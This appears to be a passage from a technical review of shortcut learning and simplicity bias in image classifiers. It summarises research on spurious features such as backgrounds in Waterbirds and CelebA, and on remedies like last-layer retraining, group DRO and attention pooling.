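*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this bias can be so extreme that a network uses only the simplest feature. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by it. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands needs six.

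In one test, Shah and colleagues used an early version of Dominoes in which the digit and the car or truck below it always matched the label. Four kinds of image network reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the vehicles between images had essentially no effect on their logits. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. In another test, networks relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer and data with two fully predictive features. In that setting, the weights on the harder feature barely move from their starting values.

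In all of these cases the simple feature always predicted the correct label, so the factor $4p(1-p)$ is 0. Training should therefore barely strengthen the harder feature once the network has fitted the simple one.

A further experiment is harder to explain in this way. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could correctly classify only 95% of examples, while each complex feature could still classify all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. But they got between 98% and almost 100% of training examples right, presumably by memorising most of the ones that the simple feature misclassified. Memorising an example removes its error, so that example no longer pushes the network to learn the complex features.

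Qiu and colleagues avoided memorisation by giving their networks new examples at every step. The inputs were strings of +1s and −1s, and the features were functions of their entries. For example, the spurious feature could be the product of 4 entries and the core feature the product of 10 others. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, and even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one caused a noticeable delay. But they eventually learned the core feature, and fitted it perfectly even when the spurious feature was right 99% of the time. They also kept the spurious feature, unless its correlation with the label was weak (around 60%), in which case it faded as they learned the core feature.

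Networks do not always learn the spurious feature before the core one. When Qiu and colleagues used features that a network can build up in stages, with each easy part helping it learn the next, the network improved on the core and spurious features at the same time. This matters for methods that stop training early and treat the misclassified examples as the conflict examples, because those methods assume that the network learns the spurious feature first and separately.

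### A proof for an XOR core feature

Most proofs about shortcuts simplify the network or its training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses ordinary training from start to finish, though for a very small problem. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are the same. This is the XOR function, and neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number, $x_3$, is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a small fraction of examples, and the network can read it directly. The other numbers are random.

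The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once, estimating the gradient from a new batch of examples at each step.

Earlier work had shown that such a network learns XOR when there is no spurious feature, using a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the fraction of conflict examples is far below $1/\log d$, the spurious feature still dominates after a comparable amount of training. For some constant $C$, and with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$, the network's accuracy satisfies

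$$\text{matching examples: } \geq 1 - d^{-C} \qquad\quad \text{conflict examples: } \leq d^{-C}$$

For large $d$, the network therefore gets nearly all matching examples right and nearly all conflict examples wrong, just as it would if it used $x_3$ alone.

The proof divides training into three stages. In the first, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on $x_3$ takes on the same sign as the unit's output weight. In the second, the spurious weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but the spurious weights also get a constant extra push that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which puts them far ahead. In the last and longest stage, the network is already confident on matching examples, so their gradients become exponentially small and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

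The condition on conflict examples is strict, because their share must shrink to zero as $d$ grows. The theorem also describes the network only up to a particular training time, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later. Because the theorem concerns very large $d$, it gives no threshold to apply to the 5% share of conflict examples in Waterbirds.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation for a fixed share of conflict examples, but no full proof. In simulations with $d = 100$ and enough conflict examples, several hidden units began to learn XOR around step 500. Those units had small spurious weights, while other units kept the spurious feature.

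The simplified calculation follows one hidden unit whose spurious weight has already settled. Its XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which contains the same $2p(1-p)$ as the bird example. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the spurious weight at time 18 when 5% of examples conflict, at time 59 when 1% do, and at time 404 when 0.1% do, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Under these assumptions the core feature always catches up, but training may well end first.

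### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The *neural tangent kernel* describes how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. Two photographs of a forest have many pixels in common, so a step that raises the "landbird" score for one will usually raise it for the other. When thousands of photographs share a background, these effects add up, and the network quickly learns to associate land backgrounds with the "landbird" label.

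An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the dataset that the network learns independently of the other eigenfunctions, and its *eigenvalue* determines how fast the network learns it. For very wide networks and a squared-error loss, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the time. By the time the network has removed 90% of the error along one pattern, it has removed only about 21% along a pattern with a tenth of the eigenvalue.

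Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study data that falls into clusters, such as landbirds on land or waterbirds on land. They prove that in a linear network, patterns aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. Shortcuts therefore have the largest eigenvalues, because most of the examples share them. In a small nonlinear image network, they found that the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended on the background in Waterbirds, and on the edges of the face or the background, rather than the hair, in CelebA.

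More surprisingly, the larger clusters keep more influence after training has finished. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster that contains a fraction $\pi$ of the data has the size

$$\frac{\pi}{V + \pi}$$

where $V$ is the average variance within clusters. If $V$ is 0, every cluster gets a weight of 1, whatever its size. If $V$ is 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets 0.83 and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. Variation between images of the same kind is therefore enough to keep the core feature outweighed, even with unlimited training.

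Pezeshki and colleagues proposed replacing weight decay with a penalty on large logits, and proved that, in their model, this stops features from interfering with each other. Lim and colleagues found that the preference for large clusters can persist even with this penalty.

Their result also seems to conflict with that of Hermann and colleagues because the two groups measure different things. Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no bias towards more available features and that ReLU networks do. They measure bias by subtracting the best classifier's reliance on a feature from the network's, whereas the weights in the formula above are those of the best linear fit to the training data. A linear network can thus rely heavily on a shortcut and have a shortcut bias of zero. Their proof for ReLU networks uses several approximations, and the effect appears only in the ninth derivative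 of their sensitivity measure, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias but not a meaningful size.

### Weight decay and the later loss of shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, try to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. They assume that it can fit the training data either with the shortcut or with the core feature, that it finds the shortcut solution first, and that this solution needs larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a small percentage at each step, so it should slowly move the network towards the core solution. If $V_{sc}$ and $V_{st}$ are the sums of the squared weights in the shortcut and core solutions, the delay should be proportional to

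$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{sc}}{V_{st}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. Weak decay should leave the network with the shortcut, moderate decay should produce a delayed switch, and strong decay should prevent learning.

The evidence for this is weak. Truong and Truong put coloured borders on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a colour for each of the ten classes, and tested the networks on photographs without borders. When the border matched the class 95% of the time, accuracy was 58–69% with weak weight decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. The networks with weak decay were expected to keep relying on the border, but they recognised the objects best. The delay also did not vary as $1/\lambda$. On Waterbirds the weights grew and shrank as predicted, but the network didn't switch features. The paper is also inconsistent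 about its central assumption, because it defines the shortcut solution as the one with larger weights but treats it as the one with smaller weights in one of its arguments for why the network finds it first.

In the same experiments, with moderate weight decay, accuracy without borders fell as the border matched the class more often. Accuracy was 78% when the border matched half of the time, 75% when it matched 80% of the time, 58.5% when it matched 95% of the time, and 10%, no better than guessing, when it always matched.

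### Suppressed, delayed or outweighed

In all of these accounts, networks tend to learn the more available feature first, which slows learning of the other. The accounts differ in what eventually happens to the core feature, mainly because their assumptions about conflict examples differ. If there are no conflict examples, or their share shrinks towards zero, training suppresses the core feature. If their share is fixed and every step uses new data, training only delays it. If images of the same kind vary a lot, a network may learn the core feature and still give it less weight than the shortcut. Ordinary image training probably involves all three effects. Waterbirds has only 240 conflict examples, which the network sees again in every epoch and can memorise, so early in training they may stop increasing its reliance on the bird.

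The amount of data matters for a related reason. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. That description includes the bits needed to describe the classifier and the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and only the second part grows with the dataset. Suppose a bird classifier takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a background classifier. If the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, correcting the background classifier's mistakes takes 0.29 bits per photograph, so the bird classifier gives the shorter total description above about 3,500 photographs. If the background is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about 12,400.

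Marty and colleagues compared such predictions with the dataset sizes at which real networks changed their main feature on a version of the coloured digits, and found a correlation of 0.976. But the networks changed gradually, while the theory covers only classifiers that use one feature or the other. So it can predict when the core feature becomes the main one, but not how networks mix the two features before and after that point. In some of the experiments, the spurious feature was the more complicated one, a watermark with many variants that predicted the label better than the digit did. With this watermark, more data moved the networks away from the core feature.

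The training method also affects which features a network learns. Li and colleagues model training as an evolutionary game in which each training example is a player. Its strategy is to train either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the core feature, and it gains when the updates from other examples also lower its own loss. In their analysis, gradient descent on the full dataset ends up training mainly the shortcut part, while the randomness of small batches shifts training to the core part. In their experiments, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, and random noise in the images increased it. The analysis assumes that the two parts already exist and don't overlap, so it can't explain how they form.

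Small batches may not help with other optimisers. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates of similar size in all directions, so networks learn strong and weak features at more similar speeds. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares it with SGD on handwritten digits that also contain a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and SGD concentrated on it, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that small batches make Muon learn features one after another again, which restores the bias towards simple solutions.

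Changing the optimisation can make a network learn a feature it had ignored. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training a network, identifying the main directions in its weights, and training again with those directions blocked. After several rounds, networks learned complex features in a case of extreme simplicity bias.

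## Where the two features sit in the network and how they are added together

When a network gets conflict examples wrong, its feature extractor may carry too little information about the bird, or its last layer may give that information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished these two causes by training ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds and testing each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

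| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background match in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On grey backgrounds, all four networks scored within two points of each other. Even the one trained without conflict examples correctly classified about 94% of the birds in its weaker class, so its extractor must have encoded the birds well.

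The last row shows that unfamiliar clutter can lower the accuracies in the middle column even when a network has learned no shortcut. The network in that row was trained on grey images, so it could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet backgrounds reduced its accuracy to 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained at 95% correlation. The fall from 91.9% to 38.4% as the correlation rises is better evidence of a learned shortcut, because all three of those networks were trained on images with backgrounds.

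Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the label was the background and the bird became the spurious feature. At 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on full images and 93.1% with the birds removed. At 100% correlation, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. These results are close to those for the original task, so networks rely on the spurious feature to a similar degree in both. However, a network trained on scenes without birds still scored 91.8% on scenes with them. Birds therefore interfere with background classification much less than backgrounds interfere with bird classification, perhaps because birds cover fewer pixels.

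### Logit additivity

To see how the network combines the two features, Kirichenko and colleagues compared its logits for each whole test image, for the bird alone and for the background alone. The logits for the bird and the background added up to roughly the logit for the whole image, which they call *logit additivity*. On Waterbirds, a real network therefore behaves somewhat like the invented classifier $2c + 3s$, except that the size of each term varies between photographs. The evidence is a set of scatter plots for one trained network, with no numerical measure of how closely the sum fits.

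The design of the network explains part of this. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a grid of locations with 2,048 numbers at each. *Global average pooling* then averages each number over the whole grid, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of the averages. Both steps are linear. If $a_k$ is the vector at location $k$, $N$ the number of locations, $v$ the last layer's weights for a class and $b$ a constant, the logit is

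$$z = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} v\cdot a_k$$

Each location therefore adds its own term. If the vectors at the bird's locations did not depend on the background, and those at the background's locations did not depend on the bird, the two logits would add up exactly, apart from $b$ and the grey areas' contribution. This independence is not guaranteed, because each location in a late layer has already taken in information from much of the image. Rough additivity suggests that the network does not combine bird and background in complicated ways before pooling.

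### Last-layer retraining

If the extractor encodes the bird well and the last layer gives it too little weight, it should be enough to fit new weights. Kirichenko and colleagues call this Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The procedure is:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without using any information about groups.
2. Discard the last layer, pass held-out images through the feature extractor, and store the resulting vector $e(x)$ for each.
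3. Keep every image from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Rescale each entry of the vectors to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. Fit a new last layer to these vectors by logistic regression.
6. Repeat with ten different random samples and average the weights.

With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and $m$ images, step 5 finds the weights $v$ and constant $b$ that minimise

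$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\big(1+e^{-y_i(v\cdot e(x_i)+b)}\big) + \lambda\sum_j |v_j|$$

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly 0. This helps because there are far more weights (2,048) than images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ by fitting the new layer on half of the validation data and checking worst-group accuracy on the other half.

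Retraining works because the background no longer predicts the label in the balanced sample. In the gradient formulas for the bird example, setting $p = 0.5$ makes any positive background weight shrink towards 0, while the bird weight keeps growing.

On Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background was useful evidence in the common groups. The balanced images alone were not enough to train a whole network. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

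They also trained the extractor without either conflict group. Worst-group accuracy was then 31.9% before retraining and 89.9% after retraining on a balanced sample of the training set. They then varied the original network's learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation. Across eight settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. A standard network's accuracy on conflict examples is therefore a poor guide to what its extractor encodes.

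Coloured digits make a cleaner test, because the network in that experiment was small and had not been pretrained on other images. Each of the five classes contains two digits and is assigned its own colour, and a chosen fraction of the training images have the colour of their class.

| Correlation strength | Standard training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
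| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At a correlation of 99.5%, the original network misclassified every image in its worst group, but a new last layer could classify 80.4% of that group correctly from the same vectors. This is 14 points below the accuracy of a network trained without the correlation, so the extractor does lose some information about the digit when a shortcut is very reliable, as expected from gradient starvation. Last-layer retraining also makes ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds and textures, and later sections describe by how much.

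### Group DRO and the weighting of features

An older approach changes the training itself. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. During training, the method gives more weight to groups with high losses. It needs group labels for all training examples, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the small balanced set.

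Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO produces a better feature extractor or only a better last layer. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy and standard training reached 68.8%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on the same balanced data, group DRO reached 90.0% and standard training 91.1%. Nearly all of group DRO's advantage therefore lay in how the last layer weighted the features.

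Results were similar across six image and text datasets. After retraining, none of the specialised methods tested beat standard training by more than 1 or 2 points. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from retraining, except on a set of satellite images where the retraining data came from later years than the training data. Their last layers were already close to the best possible for their features.

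Other training choices that seem to reduce reliance on a shortcut can also work mainly through the last layer. Group DRO often does well only if training stops early. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained for longer had low worst-group accuracy, but retraining the last layer largely restored it. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterward.

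The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. A large convolutional network pretrained on an extended version of ImageNet reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

### How much the network learned before it saw the dataset

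Most of these image networks start from weights already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. To measure how much this pretraining contributes, Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds and fitted only a last layer on the balanced validation images. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% for a network also trained on Waterbirds. They therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns good features.

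When Kirichenko and colleagues instead started from random weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.9%, and retraining raised it only to 53.9%. With under 5,000 training images, the network had not learned to recognise birds well. On the much larger CelebA, also starting from random weights, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. The claim that standard training learns core features alongside a shortcut therefore has better support from CelebA and the coloured digits than from Waterbirds, where it first drew attention.

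Dominoes needs a similar check. When the top digit always matched the label, Kirichenko and colleagues could still decode the lower image from the extractor if it showed handwritten digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks. They then trained control networks on the top digits alone, so that training did not encourage learning about the lower images, and retrained the last layers on the full images. The controls reached 92.5% accuracy for handwritten digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles, against 50% for guessing.

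At 100% correlation, the networks that had trained on both halves did no better than these controls on clothing or vehicles. They did clearly better only on handwritten digits, where they scored about 99%. Edge and stroke detectors learned from digits are apparently good enough to tell a coat from a dress, so being able to read a feature from an extractor does not prove that the extractor learned it by training on that feature's label. At 95% and 99% correlation, the networks beat the controls on all three kinds of picture.

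### Noisy core features

In the experiments so far, the core feature always determines the label and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this one of the most canonical cases in the field. However, real labels contain mistakes, and the core feature may not always be enough to determine the correct label.

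Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse what happens when both features are noisy. Their model predicts a number $y$ rather than a class. In simplified form, the core feature $c$ and the spurious feature $s$ are related to it in the training data by

$$y = c + \varepsilon_c \qquad\quad s = y + \varepsilon_s$$

where the independent noise terms $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$ have variances $\eta_c^2$ and $\eta_s^2$. In the test data $s$ is pure noise, $s = \varepsilon_s$. The prediction with the smallest squared error on the training data is

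$$\alpha c + (1-\alpha)s, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

Each feature gets a weight in proportion to the variance of the other's noise. The core feature gets 80% of the weight if its noise has a quarter of the variance of the spurious feature's noise, and 20% if its noise has four times the variance. With no core noise, the spurious feature gets no weight, as in the regression on bird and background in an earlier section.

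Suppose the extractor has merged the two features into the single number $\alpha c + (1-\alpha)s$. A new last layer can only rescale it. Multiplying by $1/\alpha$ restores $c$ to full strength but also amplifies the noise, so on test data the prediction becomes

$$c + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\varepsilon_s = c + \frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\,\varepsilon_s$$

Using $c$ alone gives the best possible squared error, $\eta_c^2$. The amplified noise adds $\eta_c^4/\eta_s^2$, which makes the error $1 + \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the best possible. If $\eta_c^2$ is a quarter of $\eta_s^2$, the error is 25% higher than the best possible.

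Ye and colleagues prove that the same factor is an upper limit for two-layer linear networks after long training, if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. When the spurious feature is much less noisy, they prove that the error after retraining stays far above the best possible.

They tested this on real networks by flipping some of the training labels. In Waterbirds, the background disagreed with the label in 5% of training images, and they varied how often the bird disagreed with it (the core noise) from 0% to 10%. At each setting, they retrained the last layer of two feature extractors, one trained only on ImageNet and one also trained on the noisy Waterbirds data. The extra training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without core noise and lowered it by 5.5 points at 10%. It was already harmful at 6%, just above the noise in the background. On Dominoes, the effect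 ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. On CelebA, the extra training still helped slightly at 10% core noise.

Freeze then Train first finds the directions in which the pretrained features vary most, without using the labels, and freezes them. The network then learns further features in the standard way. With 10% core noise on Waterbirds, this gave 92.4% accuracy on the worst group after retraining, against 87.6% for standard training. With no core noise, it was half a percentage point worse. The frozen features preserve information that the network would otherwise lose when trained on noisy labels.

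### Coloured patches in skin images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. They pasted patches onto existing images to get malignant examples with patches for retraining and testing.

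| Group | Standard training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

On lesions without a patch, accuracy rose by 21 points for malignant lesions but fell by almost 17 points for benign ones. Patches cannot directly explain either change. The training data has about 7.5 benign images for each malignant one, while the retraining data has equal numbers, so much of the improvement on malignant lesions probably comes from the classifier predicting "malignant" more often.

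Adding a patch to a malignant image made almost no difference to the standard network's accuracy, although it should have lowered it if the network treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion. After retraining, the network was more accurate on images with patches in both classes, possibly because pasted patches look different from real ones, so the new last layer could use pasted patches as a sign of cancer and real ones as a sign of its absence.

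Le and colleagues also found that the new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of the extractor's outputs, or neurons, for the skin images and to 65% for Waterbirds. Many of the discarded neurons responded mainly to patches or to the edges of the image, and some of those with large weights responded only to the lesion. Other neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and the new last layer kept some of these. The evidence for what the neurons responded to comes from heat maps of a few example images, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

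### Mixing by average pooling

Chew and Wang trace these mixed neurons to average pooling. They used a version of Dominoes with ten object classes, in which the digit matches the label in 95% of training images. Their network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, produces 512 *feature maps*, each recording one channel's activation at every location in the image. For each map, they calculated the Core Effect Percentage (CEP), which is the effect of swapping the core feature as a fraction of the summed effects of swapping each of the two features.

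The CEP was around 50% for many whole maps, so the same channel responded to both features. At single locations within a map, it was often close to 0% or 100%. For example, a channel might respond to the digit in the top half and the object in the bottom half. Average pooling then turns the whole map into one number, so a last layer that receives only this number has no information about which half the response came from.

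Chew and Wang replaced the average with *attention pooling*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. In simplified form, if $A_{jk}$ is the activation of channel $j$ at location $k$, the two kinds of pooling are

$$\text{average: } h_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k A_{jk} \qquad\quad \text{attention: } h_j = \sum_k a_{jk}A_{jk}$$

They kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained only a new last layer and the part that computes the weights $a_{jk}$, using 1,000 balanced images. The table gives the CEP of the networks' predictions.

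| Method | Core Effect Percentage |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.6% |
| Retraining with one extra layer before the last | 83.0% |
| Retraining the last convolutional layer as well | 85.7% |
| Attention pooling with a new last layer | 95.2% |
| Standard training on data without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |

The last row is a better target than 100%, because even a network that gains nothing from using the digit changes its output slightly when the digit changes. Attention pooling almost reaches that target. When Chew and Wang trained the same module to recognise the digit instead, the CEP fell to 6.1%. The fixed layers therefore contain both features in a form that lets the module select either one almost alone.

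A linear last layer can sometimes isolate one feature even when the channels mix both. If one channel contains $c + s$ after pooling and another contains $c - s$, adding them leaves $2c$. This cancellation is impossible if every channel mixes the features in the same proportion, as in the noisy-feature model, which merges them into a single number. Even when cancellation is possible, the weights that achieve it can be hard to find from a limited number of images that vary a lot. Either problem could explain why last-layer retraining stops at 81.6%.

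Accuracy improved less than CEP changed. On conflict examples in Dominoes, accuracy was 67.5% after standard training, 75.6% after last-layer retraining and 79.0% with attention pooling. On Waterbirds, the figures were 67.4%, 73.3% and 74.6%. A network can rely almost entirely on the core feature and still often misidentify it, particularly without pretraining. Attention pooling was no better than last-layer retraining on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so choosing locations cannot separate them.

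### Swapping layers between networks

Last-layer retraining divides the network at only one point. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, vary that point to find where in the network the damage arises. They train one network on clean data, in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and another on skewed data, in which the feature nearly always matches the label. They then build hybrids with early layers trained on one kind of data and later layers trained on the other.

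Let $E_{CS}$ be the error on clean test images of a hybrid with early layers trained on clean data and later layers on skewed data, and define $E_{SC}$, $E_{CC}$ and $E_{SS}$ in the same way. The extra error caused by the skew is $E_{SS} - E_{CC}$, which one can split in two ways:

$$E_{SS} - E_{CC} = \underbrace{(E_{SS} - E_{CS})}_{\text{spurious encoding}} + (E_{CS} - E_{CC})$$

$$E_{SS} - E_{CC} = \underbrace{(E_{SC} - E_{CC})}_{\text{core forgetting}} + (E_{SS} - E_{SC})$$

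*Spurious encoding* is the error that disappears when the early layers learn from clean data and the later layers learn from skewed data. *Core forgetting* is the error that remains when the early layers learn from skewed data and the later layers use clean data to adapt to those early layers.

For a fair comparison, the hybrids must train under the same conditions as the original networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train each hybrid alongside the network from which it borrows layers. At every step, both train on the same examples, with and without the skew. The hybrid updates only its own layers and copies the current version of the borrowed ones, so its own layers can adapt gradually, as they would in ordinary training.

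In the skewed data, 127 of every 128 images had a spurious feature chosen to match the label. In the CIFAR-10 version, this feature was a digit blended into the corner of the photograph. Each network was divided into six blocks, from the first convolution to the last layer, and the dividing point was moved one block at a time. The table shows how much each block added to encoding and forgetting in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, as a percentage of the extra error.

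| Block | Encoding, CIFAR-10 | Encoding, Waterbirds | Encoding, CelebA | Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | Forgetting, Waterbirds | Forgetting, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first convolution) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 11.7 | −3.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 18.9 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 45.6 | 27.2 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 35.4 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 28.6 | 15.9 |
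| 6 (last layer) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 76.1 | 67.0 | 80.2 |

Encoding builds up earlier in the network than forgetting. On Waterbirds, the clean network had an error of 2.1% and the skewed one 18.2%. A last layer trained on skewed data but attached to a clean extractor would have an error of about 2.2%, because using the background helps little when the extractor is clean. With a skewed extractor and a clean last layer, the error is about 7.4%. Fitting the last layer to clean data therefore removes about two-thirds of the added error, and the remaining third comes from the extractor.

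The term "forgetting" is slightly misleading for the last layer, which has no features of its own to lose. Its percentage measures how much error a better last layer can remove, much as last-layer retraining does. This percentage was between 67% and 88% across four kinds of network and all three datasets, which supports the view of Kirichenko and colleagues that most of the harm comes from how the last layer weights the features. Nearly all the rest comes from block 5 and the blocks just before it, where the extractor does lose information about the core feature.

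Tsoy and Konstantinov also changed one block at a time and found that no single block accounted for the shortcut. In the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training only one block on skewed data caused at most 5% of the extra error. Training one block on clean data removed up to 66% of it, and the separate reductions added up to about 144%. This resembles the AND gate from the section on shares, because the shortcut needs several blocks to work together and disrupting one of them can remove much of it.

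The order in which the layers are trained also matters. Fitting the last layer on clean data to an extractor already trained on skewed images removed 76% of the extra error. Training the last layer on clean data together with a clean extractor, and then training the other five blocks on skewed images to work with that last layer, removed only 2.7%. Those blocks could still learn to pass on the spurious digit in a form the last layer would use.

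Where a network encodes a spurious feature depends on the feature and the architecture. Networks encode the corner digit mostly in the middle blocks, or even earlier in a vision transformer. They encode gender in CelebA mostly in block 5, presumably because recognising it takes more processing. Dataset and architecture together explain more than 80% of the variation in location. A method that protects a network by freezing certain layers or slowing their learning would therefore have to choose different layers for different spurious features and architectures.

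## Backgrounds and surroundings in image classification

The makers of Waterbirds chose its spurious feature and set how often it matched the label. Ordinary photographs are not controlled in this way, so researchers separate objects from their backgrounds and recombine them to measure how much a network relies on the background.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues merged 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. They then separated the objects in the photographs from their backgrounds and made seven altered versions of the dataset. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 they trained on unaltered photographs of the nine classes. Guessing would give 11%.

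| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in the list | 71.2% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
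| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |

The *background gap* is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand, here 14.3 points. Both versions contain pasted objects with rough edges, so the effect of pasting mostly cancels out. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs gives a gap of 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those appear even when the new background comes from the right class. Like the conflict share in an earlier section, the background gap counts only changed decisions, so it can be small even when the background contributes much of the logit.

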